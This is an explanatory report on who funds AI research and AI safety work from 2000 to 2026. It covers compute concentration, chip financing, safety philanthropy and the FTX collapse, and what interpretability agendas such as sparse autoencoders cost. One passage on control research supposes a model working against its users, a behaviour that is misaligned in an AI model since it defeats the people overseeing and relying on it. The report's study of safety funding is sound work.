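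By one measure, the diversity of AI research rose strongly after 2012 and levelled off from 2017. A measure of how evenly research was spread over the topics gave much the same result. A third measure, which ignores how many papers each topic has, levelled off earlier. So deep learning's first years broadened AI research, probably because it opened up subjects such as attacks on image classifiers. After that, the range of research was closer to standing still than to narrowing.

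Papers with company authors were less diverse than the rest on every measure. They concentrated on language, vision, recommendation systems and computing hardware, and paid less attention to health, ethics and methods other than deep learning. The evidence is weaker for individual organisations. Klinger and colleagues compared 188 of them, adjusting for how much each published, and in 13 of 18 versions of the calculation the difference between companies and others could have been due to chance. MIT, Stanford, Carnegie Mellon and Berkeley were among the least diverse organisations, so company ownership can't be the whole explanation. Leading universities may follow the same promising results as companies, or depend on the same partners.

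Klinger and colleagues' data stop in August 2020, more than two years before ChatGPT. Hao and colleagues found that papers on foundation models grew from 2% of accepted papers at eight conferences in 2022 to 35% in 2024. Research converged rapidly on one kind of technology, though these papers ask many different questions about it. *Multi-Dimensional Knowledge Profiling with Large-Scale Literature Database and Hierarchical Retrieval* (Xue, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) groups more than 100,000 conference papers from 2020 to 2025 by topic. Work on safety and robustness grew fastest, while older subjects such as neural machine translation flattened or declined. These growth rates are approximate because coverage is uneven, with 264 papers from the main machine-learning conferences for 2020 and 4,703 for 2021. The study does not measure diversity, so nobody has yet repeated Klinger's test on the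 years when company spending grew most.

### Does more computing buy more influence?

In language-processing research from 2020 to 2023, computing power was much more concentrated than citations or awards. *More Computational Resources Do Not Ensure Higher Scholarly Impact* reports that each year, the fifth of papers with the most powerful GPUs had 84% to 90% of all the reported computing power, but 27% to 32% of the citations and 20% to 33% of the awards. Among papers on the same topic in the same year, those with ten times the computing power tended to rank about 3.5 places higher in a citation ranking of 100.

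Hao and colleagues found a stronger link. In their data, institutions with more computing power tended to produce more highly cited work, and greater access to GPUs went with higher acceptance rates. Topic choice may explain some of the difference between the two studies, since well-equipped institutions may work on more fashionable topics, and a comparison within one topic removes that advantage. Both studies also rely on what authors choose to report. Only about 17% of Hao's papers gave the number of GPUs. For 140 papers, Hao and colleagues could check this number against the author's own account, and in 46% of them the author had used more GPUs than reported, sometimes for experiments left out of the paper.

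Comparing papers within a topic hides the effect that matters most for a research agenda. When researchers without chips avoid a topic, the papers they would have written about it never exist to be cited. Citation counts also favour crowded topics, where more later papers can do the citing, and they miss work that companies don't publish. The language-processing figures are good evidence that a team with few GPUs can write an influential paper, but they don't include the projects such teams gave up.

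### Making do with less

Scarcity can also push researchers towards methods that need less computing, which are useful in their own right. Khandelwal and colleagues timed a few training steps and extrapolated to estimate how long four A100 GPUs would need to train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion weights. The original training took 64 GPUs three days, or 192 GPU-days. Four A100s would need 41 days with ordinary software settings, but 18 days, or 72 GPU-days, with the best settings the group found. The savings came from faster kernels, automatic compilation and ways to save memory, which let the GPUs process more examples at once. A model seven times as large would still take the same four GPUs 170 days.

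Efficient methods let universities run experiments that had been out of reach, but they don't close the gap with large companies. A technique that cuts the computation needed for training to a third lets a university with four GPUs do work that used to take twelve, but it also triples what a company with a million GPUs can do.

A whole field can draw the wrong conclusion when nobody runs controlled comparisons. After OpenAI's image model CLIP performed unusually well in 2021, researchers gave much of the credit to its new training objective. Controlled comparisons later showed that the objective mattered less than they had thought. Khandelwal and colleagues argue that the field would explore more alternatives if smaller groups could afford to run such comparisons.

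### Studying models that other people built

Universities have increasingly turned to models that companies release. Besiroglu and colleagues found that papers studying Google's language model BERT more than tripled between 2019 and 2021 at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. In Hao's collection, the most common models were Meta's Llama family, whose weights researchers can download. Academics get far better models this way than they could train themselves, but companies decide what to release. Stanford HAI reports that developers withheld the training code for 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025.

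Besiroglu and colleagues worry that influential models will get less independent criticism. Academics, especially those with permanent posts, can publish unwelcome findings about a company's product at less risk than its employees can. Google opposed the publication of a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models, and two leaders of its ethics research, Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, lost their jobs in the dispute, though Google described Gebru's departure as a resignation. But companies see how their systems behave with millions of users, which no university can observe.

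Besiroglu and colleagues also checked 94 NeurIPS papers with new models for published code. Purely academic teams had published theirs 81% of the time. The group's statistical model predicts about 49% for teams made up entirely of company researchers, but with so few papers, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 20% to 80%. Company teams probably do publish their code less often, but how much less is very uncertain.

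The form of support may matter as well as the amount. *Open Science, Closed Models* (Trišović and Sivaloganathan, 2026) examined 104,226 scientific papers that cite foundation models. Public funding was associated with more use of open-weight models, and cloud credits from companies were associated with less. The credits may not have changed anyone's choice, because scientists who already want a closed model have a reason to apply for its maker's credits.

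### Fewer public grants

Public money remains the main alternative to company funding. Of the foundation-model papers in Hao's collection that identified the type of funder, 85% had government support. But the US National Science Foundation funded 19% of proposals in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 26%, according to Allen and Taufer. That raised the average number of proposals needed to win one grant from about four to more than five.

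NSF made about 20% fewer new grants, though its total funding held steady. The fall in grants alone would have lowered the share of proposals funded to about 21%, so the number of proposals must also have risen, by nearly a tenth. Allen and Taufer conclude that more of the money is going to fewer, larger projects. The figures cover every science that NSF supports, and AI, as a national priority, may have done better than average. But research spending in computer science has grown very unevenly. In the latest annual survey of American computing departments with doctoral programmes, it rose from $28.5 million to $45.5 million near the top of the range and hardly moved near the bottom. Public computing programmes lend researchers machines but do not pay for the years of staff time that a research agenda needs.

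### How the boom is financed

Epoch AI estimates that spending on AI chips and data centres is approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1% of world economic output. The large cloud companies that lead the construction have been raising their capital spending by about 70% a year, and this spending now takes up most of their operating profits. Unless profits grow as fast, these companies will soon have to borrow more or build less. Epoch AI says the rapid growth in spending may not continue after 2026.

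Younger companies can't pay for data centres out of profits, so they promise future payments and let others borrow against the promise. Anthropic announced a $50 billion building plan in November 2025, when its sales were running at less than $9 billion a year. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly $50 billion of debt behind it. About $34.5 billion is for Google's TPU chips:

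1. A company created for the purpose borrows from investors in stages and buys the chips.
2. Anthropic leases the chips for five years, and its payments repay the investors.
3. If Anthropic stops paying, the chip supplier Broadcom can take over the lease or arrange a sale of the chips, and it covers most of any remaining loss on $30 billion of the debt.

Investors accepted 5.75% interest on most of the debt that Broadcom supports, but wanted 8.5% on the $4.5 billion that it doesn't. Developers have borrowed about $15.2 billion for buildings at five sites, which a company called Fluidstack will rent for Anthropic's use, and Google has similarly promised to cover part of the loss if Fluidstack stops paying. The first lease at one of these sites lasts ten years.

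These payments stay the same when sales fall. Repaying $34.5 billion evenly over five years would take about $7 billion a year before interest. Anthropic can easily afford that at its May 2026 sales rate of more than $47 billion a year, but the payments would have taken most of its sales at the late 2025 rate. If a company in this position defaulted, the lenders would own used chips. AI chips have tended to offer about 30% more computing per dollar each year, so after three years a new chip gives 2.2 times as much for the money, and the old one should sell for less than half its original price. The makers of Lisp machines lost their market because newer computers likewise offered more for the money. In a general slump, many owners would be selling chips at once, and Broadcom and Google would have to honour their guarantees while their own sales were falling.

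Epoch AI concludes that financing is unlikely to be the immediate limit on growth. The evidence is good for 2026, but it comes from one company whose sales rose fivefold within months. Growth could also slow without a crash. If OpenAI and Anthropic together used 20% of the world's AI compute and quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, they would have about 80% of it within five years. They could then grow only as fast as the industry builds new capacity.

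The chips would still exist after a contraction, and cheaper rentals might help universities. The greater danger for academic research is that companies short of cash would stop releasing models and cut research that does not lead to a product.

### Compared with earlier sponsors

| | 1960s | 1980s | 2020s |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsors | ARPA and other military agencies | DARPA, the Japanese and British governments, private investors | Large technology companies and their lenders |
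| Main recipients | A few university laboratories | Universities, start-ups and computer makers | The companies' own laboratories and data centres |
| What sponsors wanted | Few specific results | Military systems and products to sell | Sales, and a lead over rivals |
| What reduced support, or could | New conditions on defence money | Costly maintenance, cheaper ordinary computers, a new DARPA manager | Falling sales, dearer loans, unused data centres |

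Strategic Computing, DARPA's programme of the 1980s, spent $1.0 billion in ten years. In the present boom, companies spend $1 trillion a year, so they match that total in about nine hours, or roughly a day after adjusting for inflation. Much of this money goes to serving customers, which DARPA never had to do.

No single sponsor now dominates as ARPA did when it provided an estimated 75% of American AI funding. A researcher turned down by one company can try another, and no single official can end a research agenda. But the companies have made very similar bets on large Transformers, buy chips from the same few suppliers, and in some cases guarantee each other's debts, so a setback at one would probably hurt the rest.

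Researchers' jobs have also become more dependent on their projects. ARPA's money went mostly to universities, where professors kept their posts when a grant ended. This job security helped Hinton and others continue working on neural networks when funding was scarce. A company researcher whose project closes loses access to its machines and may also lose the job, and would then be looking for a university post while public grants are harder to win.

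## 2000 to 2026: who has paid for AI safety research and what they funded

AI safety research is meant to make AI systems less likely to cause serious harm. Some of it, such as work on making programs reliable, is as old as computing. The branch concerned with AI more capable than people started at small charities supported by donors, and for about fifteen years hardly anyone else would pay for it.

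### Private donors, 2000 to 2015

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) began in 2000 as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. It first hoped to build a safe superhuman AI itself, and started a programming language to do so. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, Peter Thiel, a co-founder of PayPal, became a donor between 2004 and 2009. MIRI's *Top Contributors* gives the Thiel Foundation's total as $1.6 million. Jaan Tallinn, a developer of Skype, has given about the same.

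These were small sums for a research agenda. In 2016, MIRI's second-biggest fundraiser up to then raised $589,248 from 251 people, $160,000 short of its target. In the early 1970s, DARPA spent about five times that amount each year on speech understanding, before adjusting for inflation.

Tallinn also co-founded the Future of Life Institute, which ran the field's first sizeable grant competition. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in January 2015, and that July it divided about $7 million among 37 of nearly 300 applicants' projects. Most of the money went to university researchers, few of whom had any connection with MIRI. Fortune (2020) notes that Musk and Tallinn were also early backers of OpenAI, which began as a counterweight to Google. Two donors who helped start research on dangerous AI therefore also helped start one of the companies that now build the most capable models.

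### One large foundation

Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025, is funded mainly by Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. It took up AI safety about ten years ago, when most foundations still found the subject odd. In *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026), its chief executive, Alexander Berger, said the organization had seen a small chance of a very large effect on the future.

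Yearly funding totals depend on what counts as safety research. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* uses public grant databases and counts work on risks from advanced AI, but not subjects such as fairness and privacy. The *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* has the best comparison of funders for later years, but many of its figures are informed guesses.

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | Expected in 2026 |
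|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving | $46 million | $64 million | $351 million to $400 million | $1 billion |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund, mainly Tallinn's money | $30 million | $13 million | $29 million to $35 million | $30 million |
| Longview Philanthropy, which advises other donors | | | $60 million | $350 million |
| Macroscopic Ventures | | | $30 million | $100 million |
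| OpenAI Foundation | | | 0 | $250 million |

Part of the increase from 2024 to 2025 in the first row comes from a change of definition. Coefficient Giving's *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026) puts the organisation's 2024 commitments at $168 million, using a broader definition that includes computer security and programmes that train and recruit researchers. By that measure, its spending roughly doubled in 2025 and will about triple in 2026. Large multi-year grants also distort single-year totals. In 2021, for example, Open Philanthropy awarded $11 million to a centre at the University of California, Berkeley, for five years of work.

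Some of the money pays for training, which in earlier decades influenced what the next generation studied. MATS, a mentoring programme for new safety researchers, runs more than one cohort a year, each of around 100 people, and accepts 4% to 7% of applicants. It reports that over 80% of its alumni work full-time in AI safety and security, according to Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO*.

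### The FTX collapse

For most of 2022, the Future Fund was a rival to Open Philanthropy. It opened that February with money from FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange run by Sam Bankman-Fried, and talked of giving away at least $100 million in its first year and perhaps as much as $1 billion. By mid-June it had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 76 for AI worth $20 million.

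Sixty of those 76 came through an unusual scheme in which the fund gave more than 100 people budgets of $100,000 to a few million dollars to distribute as they saw fit, usually approving their choices within 72 hours. Another 15 came from an open call that attracted over 1,700 applications in three weeks. Much of this money therefore went to individuals and new projects, which larger foundations find expensive to assess. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimates that the fund had given $32 million to AI safety by August. If it had kept up that rate for a year, it would have given more than Open Philanthropy did in 2023.

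FTX filed for bankruptcy on 11 November 2022. The Future Fund's staff had resigned the day before in an open letter, writing that there were "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor" (Fortune, 2022). Nobody seems to have published a total for these unpaid grants.

Recipients who had already been paid could also lose the money, because the administrators of a bankrupt company can reclaim some payments it made before it failed. Some charities felt obliged to return grants whether or not the law required it, because customers had lost their savings.

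| Recipient | Money from FTX | What happened to it |
|---|---|---|
| Effective Ventures, a charity that housed several projects | $26.8 million | Repaid an equal sum |
| Center for AI Safety | $6.5 million | The administrators looked into recovering it in 2023 |
| Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs online forums for safety research | About $4 million | Had spent nearly all of it; the administrators rejected its first offer |
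| Alignment Research Center (ARC) | At least $1.25 million | Set aside $1.25 million to return |
| Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) | Not given | Returned all of it |

The sum for the Center for AI Safety comes from Nover's *Hard Numbers*, and the last two rows come from ARC's *Funding from FTX* and a notice by BERI. *The FTX bankruptcy statute of limitations has expired* explains that after two years most other recipients were no longer at risk of a claim, unless the administrators had already sued them or they had agreed to extend the deadline.

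ARC could easily give up its grant because it had spent little of the money and other supporters were happy to fill the gap. Organisations without such supporters could turn to Open Philanthropy, but it halted most new commitments in this area for several weeks and decided to raise its standard for grants, partly because of FTX's collapse and partly because a fall in share prices, including Facebook's, had reduced what it could give. It invited applications from people who had lost FTX money but warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction.

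Open Philanthropy provided $753,162 to help individual FTX grantees change careers, which is the clearest evidence that some work ended. In 2023, the Long-Term Future Fund, whose typical grant is about $25,000, compared with $257,000 at Open Philanthropy, reported that it was short by about $450,000 a month. This suggests that established organisations mostly found other money, while people working alone or starting something new often did not. The number of projects that never began for lack of an FTX grant is unknown because they left no record.

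The funding bust was short. Tallinn's fund increased its giving in 2023, and Open Philanthropy's AI safety staff had more trouble finding time to assess grants than finding money for them. Because the collapse had nothing to do with the research, it shows the effect of losing funding more clearly than the cuts of the 1970s, when sponsors were also reacting to disappointing results.

### Governments and companies

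In April 2023 the British government announced £100 million for a taskforce that later became its AI Safety Institute. This was more than the field's two largest private funders gave that year, though it was meant to last more than one year. The US National Science Foundation planned to spend $20 million on safety research over 2023 and 2024, but $5 million of that came from Open Philanthropy, so even this public programme depended partly on the field's main private donor. Berger, who runs the main funder of groups such as Redwood Research, told Smith that these groups would not exist without philanthropy and that government institutes have had a hard time keeping staff. He has an interest in saying so, but no other sponsor offered these groups comparable sums.

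Company spending on safety is much harder to establish. *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* estimated that OpenAI, Anthropic, DeepMind and a smaller firm, Conjecture, together spent $32 million a year, with a range of $19 million to $54 million. It multiplied the size of their safety teams by average pay, then doubled the result to cover other costs. The doubling is a rule of thumb based on two charities. MIRI's total spending was 1.6 times its wage bill, and that of Redwood Research, which runs experiments on models, was 3.3 times. Companies use far more computing than either charity, so the estimate was probably low even when it was made, and their safety teams have grown since.

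Companies have also funded safety research by outsiders. In October 2023, an industry body that includes Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI announced a $10 million fund, mainly for research on ways to test models for dangerous behaviour. In December, OpenAI, which had promised part of its computing power to safety research that July, announced $10 million in grants. The company favoured interpretability (research into what happens inside a trained model) and ways for people to supervise models more capable than themselves.

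### What three conferences accepted

A count completed in 2026 allows a comparison of this spending with published work. It covers all 55,794 papers accepted since 2019 at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, the leading machine-learning conferences. A language model used each paper's title and abstract to classify it as AI safety, meaning risks from advanced or misaligned systems, or as another topic, such as fairness or general capabilities. It then assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subjects.

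| Year | Safety papers | All accepted papers | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 2,701 | 0.3% |
| 2021 | 31 | 4,674 | 0.7% |
| 2023 | 101 | 6,619 | 1.5% |
| 2024 | 370 | 8,905 | 4.2% |
| 2025 | 744 | 12,249 | 6.1% |
| 2026, without NeurIPS | 999 | 11,979 | 8.3% |

Of the 2,328 safety papers, 657 were about interpretability, 457 were about training models to behave as intended, and 27 were about agent foundations, the mathematical theory of how an ideal reasoner should think and act. Adversarial robustness, which concerns inputs designed to fool a model, was the largest subject until interpretability overtook it in 2023.

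The papers were also searched for the names of safety organisations and funders. Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120, about 5% of the safety papers. The Long-Term Future Fund came next among philanthropies with 10, and the Future of Life Institute had 8. In 2019, five of the nine safety papers had a link to a known safety organisation or funder, compared with 150 of 954 (16%) in 2026. Most of the growth therefore came from researchers whom the specialised funders had not obviously paid. These researchers may have been drawn in by the success of language models, employers' interest or the arguments for safety research, but the count cannot distinguish between these reasons.

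The count also has limitations. The boundary between safety and neighbouring subjects is vague, so a language model given only abstracts will misclassify some papers. The search for funders used a fixed list of names and could miss an acknowledgement deep in an appendix. More seriously, many safety researchers publish reports, preprints and forum posts instead of conference papers. Control research, for example, looks for ways to prevent harm from a model that may be working against its users. Redwood Research pioneered it and received a $36 million grant from Coefficient Giving in November 2025, yet the count found only nine papers on control. A low number can therefore mean that a subject is neglected or that its researchers publish elsewhere.

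### Why agent foundations declined

Agent foundations was MIRI's main agenda in the mid-2010s. Its researchers asked, for instance, how much confidence to place in a mathematical statement before anyone has proved or refuted it, and how an agent can reason about a world that contains it. They hoped the answers would make it possible to design a powerful AI with predictable behaviour. They worked with pencil and paper, so a shortage of chips cannot explain what happened to the agenda.

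A shortage of money does not explain it well either. Open Philanthropy had strong reservations about MIRI's research when it made a first general grant of $500,000 in 2016, but it eventually gave a total of $15.9 million. In 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency investor gave about $15.6 million, MIRI's largest donation up to then. MIRI's *Transparency and Financials* still lists this investor first among its donors.

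MIRI changed course while it had this money. By the end of 2020 it had concluded that a second, more practical line of research, begun in 2017, had largely failed. In January 2024 it announced that it would put policy and public communication ahead of research. It said that alignment research, which tries to make an AI's goals match what people intend, was very unlikely to succeed in time to prevent a catastrophe. Most of the agent foundations team left later that year. An organisation can misjudge its own motives, but MIRI's stated reason is credible because it moved away from research while it had the money to continue.

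MIRI's reasons explain why it stopped, but incentives probably mattered more in why so few others took up the subject. Someone who learned interpretability could get a job at a frontier company (one that trains the most capable models), publish at the main conferences and test ideas on real models. A student of agent foundations had few possible employers and no experiments that could settle disputes. The lack of experiments is also a weakness of the agenda itself, since it gives outsiders little reason to believe that the work is progressing. The number 27 exaggerates the gap, because MIRI and the researchers around it published much of their work on their own website and forums.

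New grants may help show which of these explanations is right. In 2026 Coefficient Giving approved $160 million, its largest AI safety grant so far, for Resolution, a new organisation for rigorous alignment research led by Geoffrey Irving. It also gave the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman an initial $10 million for an institute to encourage leading mathematicians to work on AI safety, approving the grant 12 days after their first conversation. Neither grant revives MIRI's programme. But if mathematical work on safety now grows quickly without a striking new result to attract people, a lack of money and posts must have been holding it back.

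### Donors whose wealth depends on AI

Coefficient Giving supplied about 70% of the money from the eleven funders in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* in 2025, close to ARPA's estimated 75% of early American AI funding. The comparison overstates Coefficient's importance because the list leaves out governments and AI companies' own laboratories. Coefficient's share should fall to a little over half in 2026 as other funders expand. Some of the money it distributes comes from new donors. Tuna told Stanford PACS that over $200 million, across all causes, came from people other than her and Moskovitz in 2025.

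Coefficient Giving has acknowledged that it provides a large share of the field's philanthropic funding and has asked other funders to correct its blind spots. A grant-maker that backs a mistaken idea can sustain it for years when applicants have few other funders. But concentration also let Open Philanthropy fund work that a committee of ordinary AI specialists would probably have rejected in 2016, much as CIFAR had funded neural network research.

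The newer donors may add money without adding much independence, since many of them made their fortunes at the companies that safety researchers examine. Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026) reports that its seven founders have promised to give away 80% of their holdings, or $112 billion at that price. Moskovitz was also an early investor in Anthropic, but a spokesperson said that he and Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in 2025 so that they would not profit from it personally.

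Anthropic is also setting aside 5% of its shares for a public benefit fund, and the OpenAI Foundation owns 26% of OpenAI. Little of Anthropic's fund may reach independent safety researchers. Olson (2026) reports in *How AI giants will reshape global philanthropy* that the company intends to keep its safety and interpretability research in-house and use the fund for other kinds of giving.

Researchers who test or criticise a company have a conflict of interest if they accept money from its employees. Transformer's *Anthropic employees say they'll give away billions. Where will it go?* compares research organisations' rules on such donations. METR, which evaluates frontier models, refuses donations from AI companies, their executives and anyone it works with directly on major decisions about risk. Epoch AI accepts money from large AI companies, and the Center for AI Safety and MIRI have published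 no policy on gifts from those companies' employees. Transformer discloses that its main funder is Coefficient Giving, so it also has a conflict of interest in covering this subject.

Gradual selection of topics is a more likely danger than open pressure. Donors from AI companies may sincerely prefer research that makes their products safer to research that supports halting them. The head of PauseAI US, which campaigns for a halt, accuses Coefficient Giving of refusing to fund the group in order to serve Anthropic's interests. The accusation comes from a disappointed applicant, and a rejection can have many reasons. The same pattern would appear if donors and grant-makers simply agreed on which work is useful.

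No fall in AI share prices has happened on this scale, so we can only infer how one would affect this funding. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, infers that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on their valuations. For example, when investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026, the founders' pledge was worth about $38 billion, a third of its value in November. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027, and the price may be quite different by then.

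A crash would probably not end the field's funding. If Anthropic's shares lost 90% of their value, the founders' pledge would still be worth about $11 billion. Spending a tenth of that each year would be $1.1 billion, compared with the roughly $1.8 billion that the eleven funders expect to give to AI safety in 2026. But the pledge covers every cause the founders care about, including global health, and they are not obliged to spend it at that rate.

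In a slump, organisations that had expanded in expectation of more money would suffer most. Coefficient Giving is helping its grantees grow now so that they can use the new money when it comes. Redwood Research is due to receive more than $70 million over two years, and Epoch AI $68 million over three. Grants of this length would carry them through a brief slump, but afterwards they would have larger payrolls and would be applying to the same few funders at the same time. The fall in share prices in 2022 led Open Philanthropy to raise its standard for grants. AI companies under pressure might also cut their own safety teams.

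A crash would still differ from the FTX collapse because gifts of honestly acquired shares belong to the recipient once made. A charity that had already sold its donated shares could keep the money.

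## 2023 to 2026: which safety research depends on large computers or model access

Donors can pay researchers, but they cannot buy the weights of a model that its developer keeps private. This affects some safety agendas more than others. Some need many chips or a say in how a company trains its models, while others need little more than a few good mathematicians.

### What each agenda needs

Interpretability researchers need a model's weights, so they have little use for a model they can only query through a company's website or API.

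Alignment training means changing a model's weights so that it behaves as intended. It takes little computing on a small open-weight model. Training takes roughly six operations per weight for each token (a word or part of a word), so training a model with 7 billion weights on 10 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10¹⁷ operations. An H100 GPU running at 40% of its top speed of 989 trillion operations a second would need about 18 minutes. Training AlexNet in 2012 took about as much computing. But a method that works on a small model may fail on a much more capable one, and if the capable model is private, only its developer can test the method on it.

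Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising work that people cannot easily check. In one approach, called debate, two copies of a model argue for different answers, and a person who doesn't know the subject picks the winner. Suppose an experiment has 1,000 debates of 4,000 tokens each, and a judge spends ten minutes on each debate. At $20 per million tokens, the model's writing costs $80. At $30 an hour, the judges' 167 hours of work cost about $5,000. Training the model to debate better depends more on computing and model access, because it takes many more debates and control over the weights.

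Capability evaluations measure what a model can do. Evaluators can often test a released model through its public interface, but they need the company's permission to test one before its release. They also need specialists to write difficult tasks and to be timed doing them. Timing one person on each of 100 eight-hour tasks takes 800 hours.

Mathematical theory needs mathematicians, and until recently it needed almost no computing.

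The best-documented computing figure is for Gemma Scope, a set of interpretability tools from Google DeepMind. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) report using over 20% of the computing used to train GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 large language model. This is the only computing figure in the table that comes from a real project, and the others repeat the examples above.

| Agenda | Computing | Access to models | Staff | Example of a cost |
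|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | From one GPU to thousands of GPU-days | Weights | Researchers who can train and examine networks | Over 20% of GPT-3's training |
| Alignment training | Small for open models, very large for the best ones | Control over training | Engineers | 18 minutes on one H100 |
| Scalable oversight | Modest, unless it involves training | Interface, or control over training | Many judges | 167 hours of judging |
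| Capability evaluations | Grows with the length of the tasks | Interface, or early access | Specialists in each subject | 800 hours of timed work |
| Mathematical theory | Very little until recently | None until recently | A few mathematicians | Salaries |

Some safety methods also use computing after the research is finished. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* cites better monitoring while a model is running. Outsiders can invent such a method, but only the company running the model can provide the computing to use it there.

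### How a sparse autoencoder works

Between its layers, a language model represents text as long lists of numbers, called activations. A single activation is often hard to interpret because a model can represent more concepts than it has activations. Suppose a tiny model has two activations and needs to represent French, computer code and poetry. It can give each concept its own direction:

- French: (1, 0)
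- Code: (−0.5, 0.87)
- Poetry: (−0.5, −0.87)

The first activation now changes with all three concepts, so its value alone says little about the text.

A sparse autoencoder tries to recover the separate concepts. It is a small network that turns the activations *x* into a much longer list of feature strengths *f*, and then tries to rebuild *x* from that list:

*f* = σ(*Wx* + *b*)

*x̂* = *Vf* + *c*

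Here *W*, *V*, *b* and *c* are learned, and σ sets every strength below a learned threshold to zero. Training makes the following sum as small as possible:

‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ × (number of features that are not zero)

The first term measures the error in the rebuilt activations, and the second penalises long descriptions.

In the example, French text with a strength of 2 produces the activations (2, 0). Multiplying them by the three directions gives 2 for French, −1 for code and −1 for poetry. The threshold removes the negative values, and 2 × (1, 0) rebuilds the activations exactly. If the text contains French and code, each with a strength of 2, the activations are (1, 1.73). The same calculation then gives 1 for each, half their true strengths. The method therefore works best when few features are active at once. Real models have thousands of activations, so their directions can interfere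 much less.

The number λ sets how much detail the autoencoder keeps. Removing a feature of strength *s* adds about *s*² to the error and reduces the penalty by λ. If λ is 0.1, removing a feature weaker than about 0.32 lowers the sum of error and penalty. A larger λ gives shorter descriptions that are easier to read but leave out more of what the model represents.

An autoencoder's features come without labels, so researchers work out what each one means by looking at the texts that activate it. They also have no agreed way to measure how good an autoencoder is, according to Lieberum's group. In one common test, they feed the rebuilt activations back into the language model and measure how much worse it predicts text.

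### What Gemma Scope cost

Training a single autoencoder takes relatively little compute. One with 131,000 features took 45 milliseconds to process 4,096 tokens on eight of Google's older TPU chips. At that speed, training it on 8 billion tokens takes about a day.

Gemma Scope contains more than 2,000 autoencoders, which Google DeepMind trained for every layer of two open-weight models, Gemma 2 2B and 9B, and for a few layers of a larger one. The autoencoders vary in how much detail they keep. Earlier studies of modern models had usually covered one layer, which is enough to find a feature. Tracing how the model gets from one feature to the next requires autoencoders throughout the model.

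GPT-3's training took about 3.1 × 10²³ operations. A fifth of that is roughly 6.3 × 10²², or 140,000 times AlexNet's total. A single H100 would need about 1,840 days at the speed assumed earlier. A typical academic's four GPUs would need 15 months if they were all H100s. Renting H100s at $2.50 an hour each would cost about $110,000, which a good research grant could cover.

Storage was a bigger obstacle because the team saved about 20 pebibytes of activations, enough to fill more than 1,100 hard drives of 20 terabytes each. Saving them made sense because running the language models again would have cost at least ten times as much as storing the results for up to 100 days. Training one autoencoder at full speed on Gemma 2 9B also required reading more than a gibibyte from disk every second. The paper has ten authors, and much of the work it describes is engineering that few university groups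 could staff.

Google released the results for free, so other researchers don't have to repeat this work. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) compares a new method with Gemma Scope. The selected results for the new method come from training on about 50 million tokens, compared with 4 to 16 billion for Gemma Scope. A small group can run an experiment of that size. But free tools also influence which models people study, and in October 2026 this research was using a model from 2024.

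### Weight-sparse transformers

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI tried to build small Transformers, trained on Python code, that were easy to interpret from the start. After every training step, they set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, leaving only about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models.

The group wrote 20 simple tasks, such as closing a quotation with the right kind of quotation mark. For each task, a program removed as much of the model as possible without making it much less accurate. The remaining part, called a circuit, was on average 16 times smaller than the equivalent part of an ordinary model that predicted text equally well.

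The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 connections:

1. One unit in the first layer responds to any opening quotation mark. Another gives a positive number for a double mark and a negative number for a single one.
2. A later attention step uses the first unit as a key, so the end of the text can find the opening mark. It uses the second unit as a value, which copies over the type of mark.
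3. The model writes the closing mark of that type.

In another task, the model had to close a list with one bracket or two. The researchers found that the circuit averages a signal for open brackets over the whole text, so two open brackets average 0.2 in a text of 10 tokens but only 0.02 in a text of 100. They predicted that a long list would make the model use one closing bracket where it needed two, and it did. Long lists caused the same error in ordinary models of similar ability, which is good evidence that the circuit revealed something real.

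A researcher took about a day to explain each circuit by hand. At that rate, 1,000 equally simple behaviours would take one person more than four working years, so larger models would probably require automated help. Gao's group also found it hard to scale the method beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits readable.

### Checking the multiple

Gao and colleagues say that weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computing as ordinary models of similar ability, both to train and to run. Simple arithmetic gives the same range. A GPU's fastest circuits multiply whole blocks of numbers, including the zeros. If each nonzero weight is as useful as a weight in an ordinary model, a network with one nonzero weight in 100 needs 100 times as much computing as an ordinary one of equal ability, and a network with one in 1,000 needs 1,000 times as much. This makes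 the reported range plausible, but the assumption is a guess. Each nonzero weight could be more useful, because training determines its position, or less useful, because sparse networks are hard to train.

Skipping the zeros helps less than one might expect. An H100 does about 989 trillion operations a second on its block-multiplying circuits but only about 60 trillion on its general-purpose circuits, which can handle scattered weights. Because the general-purpose circuits are 16 times slower, skipping the zeros should in theory be faster only when fewer than about 6% of the weights are nonzero. The group found that it was faster only below 1%, presumably because fetching scattered numbers takes extra time.

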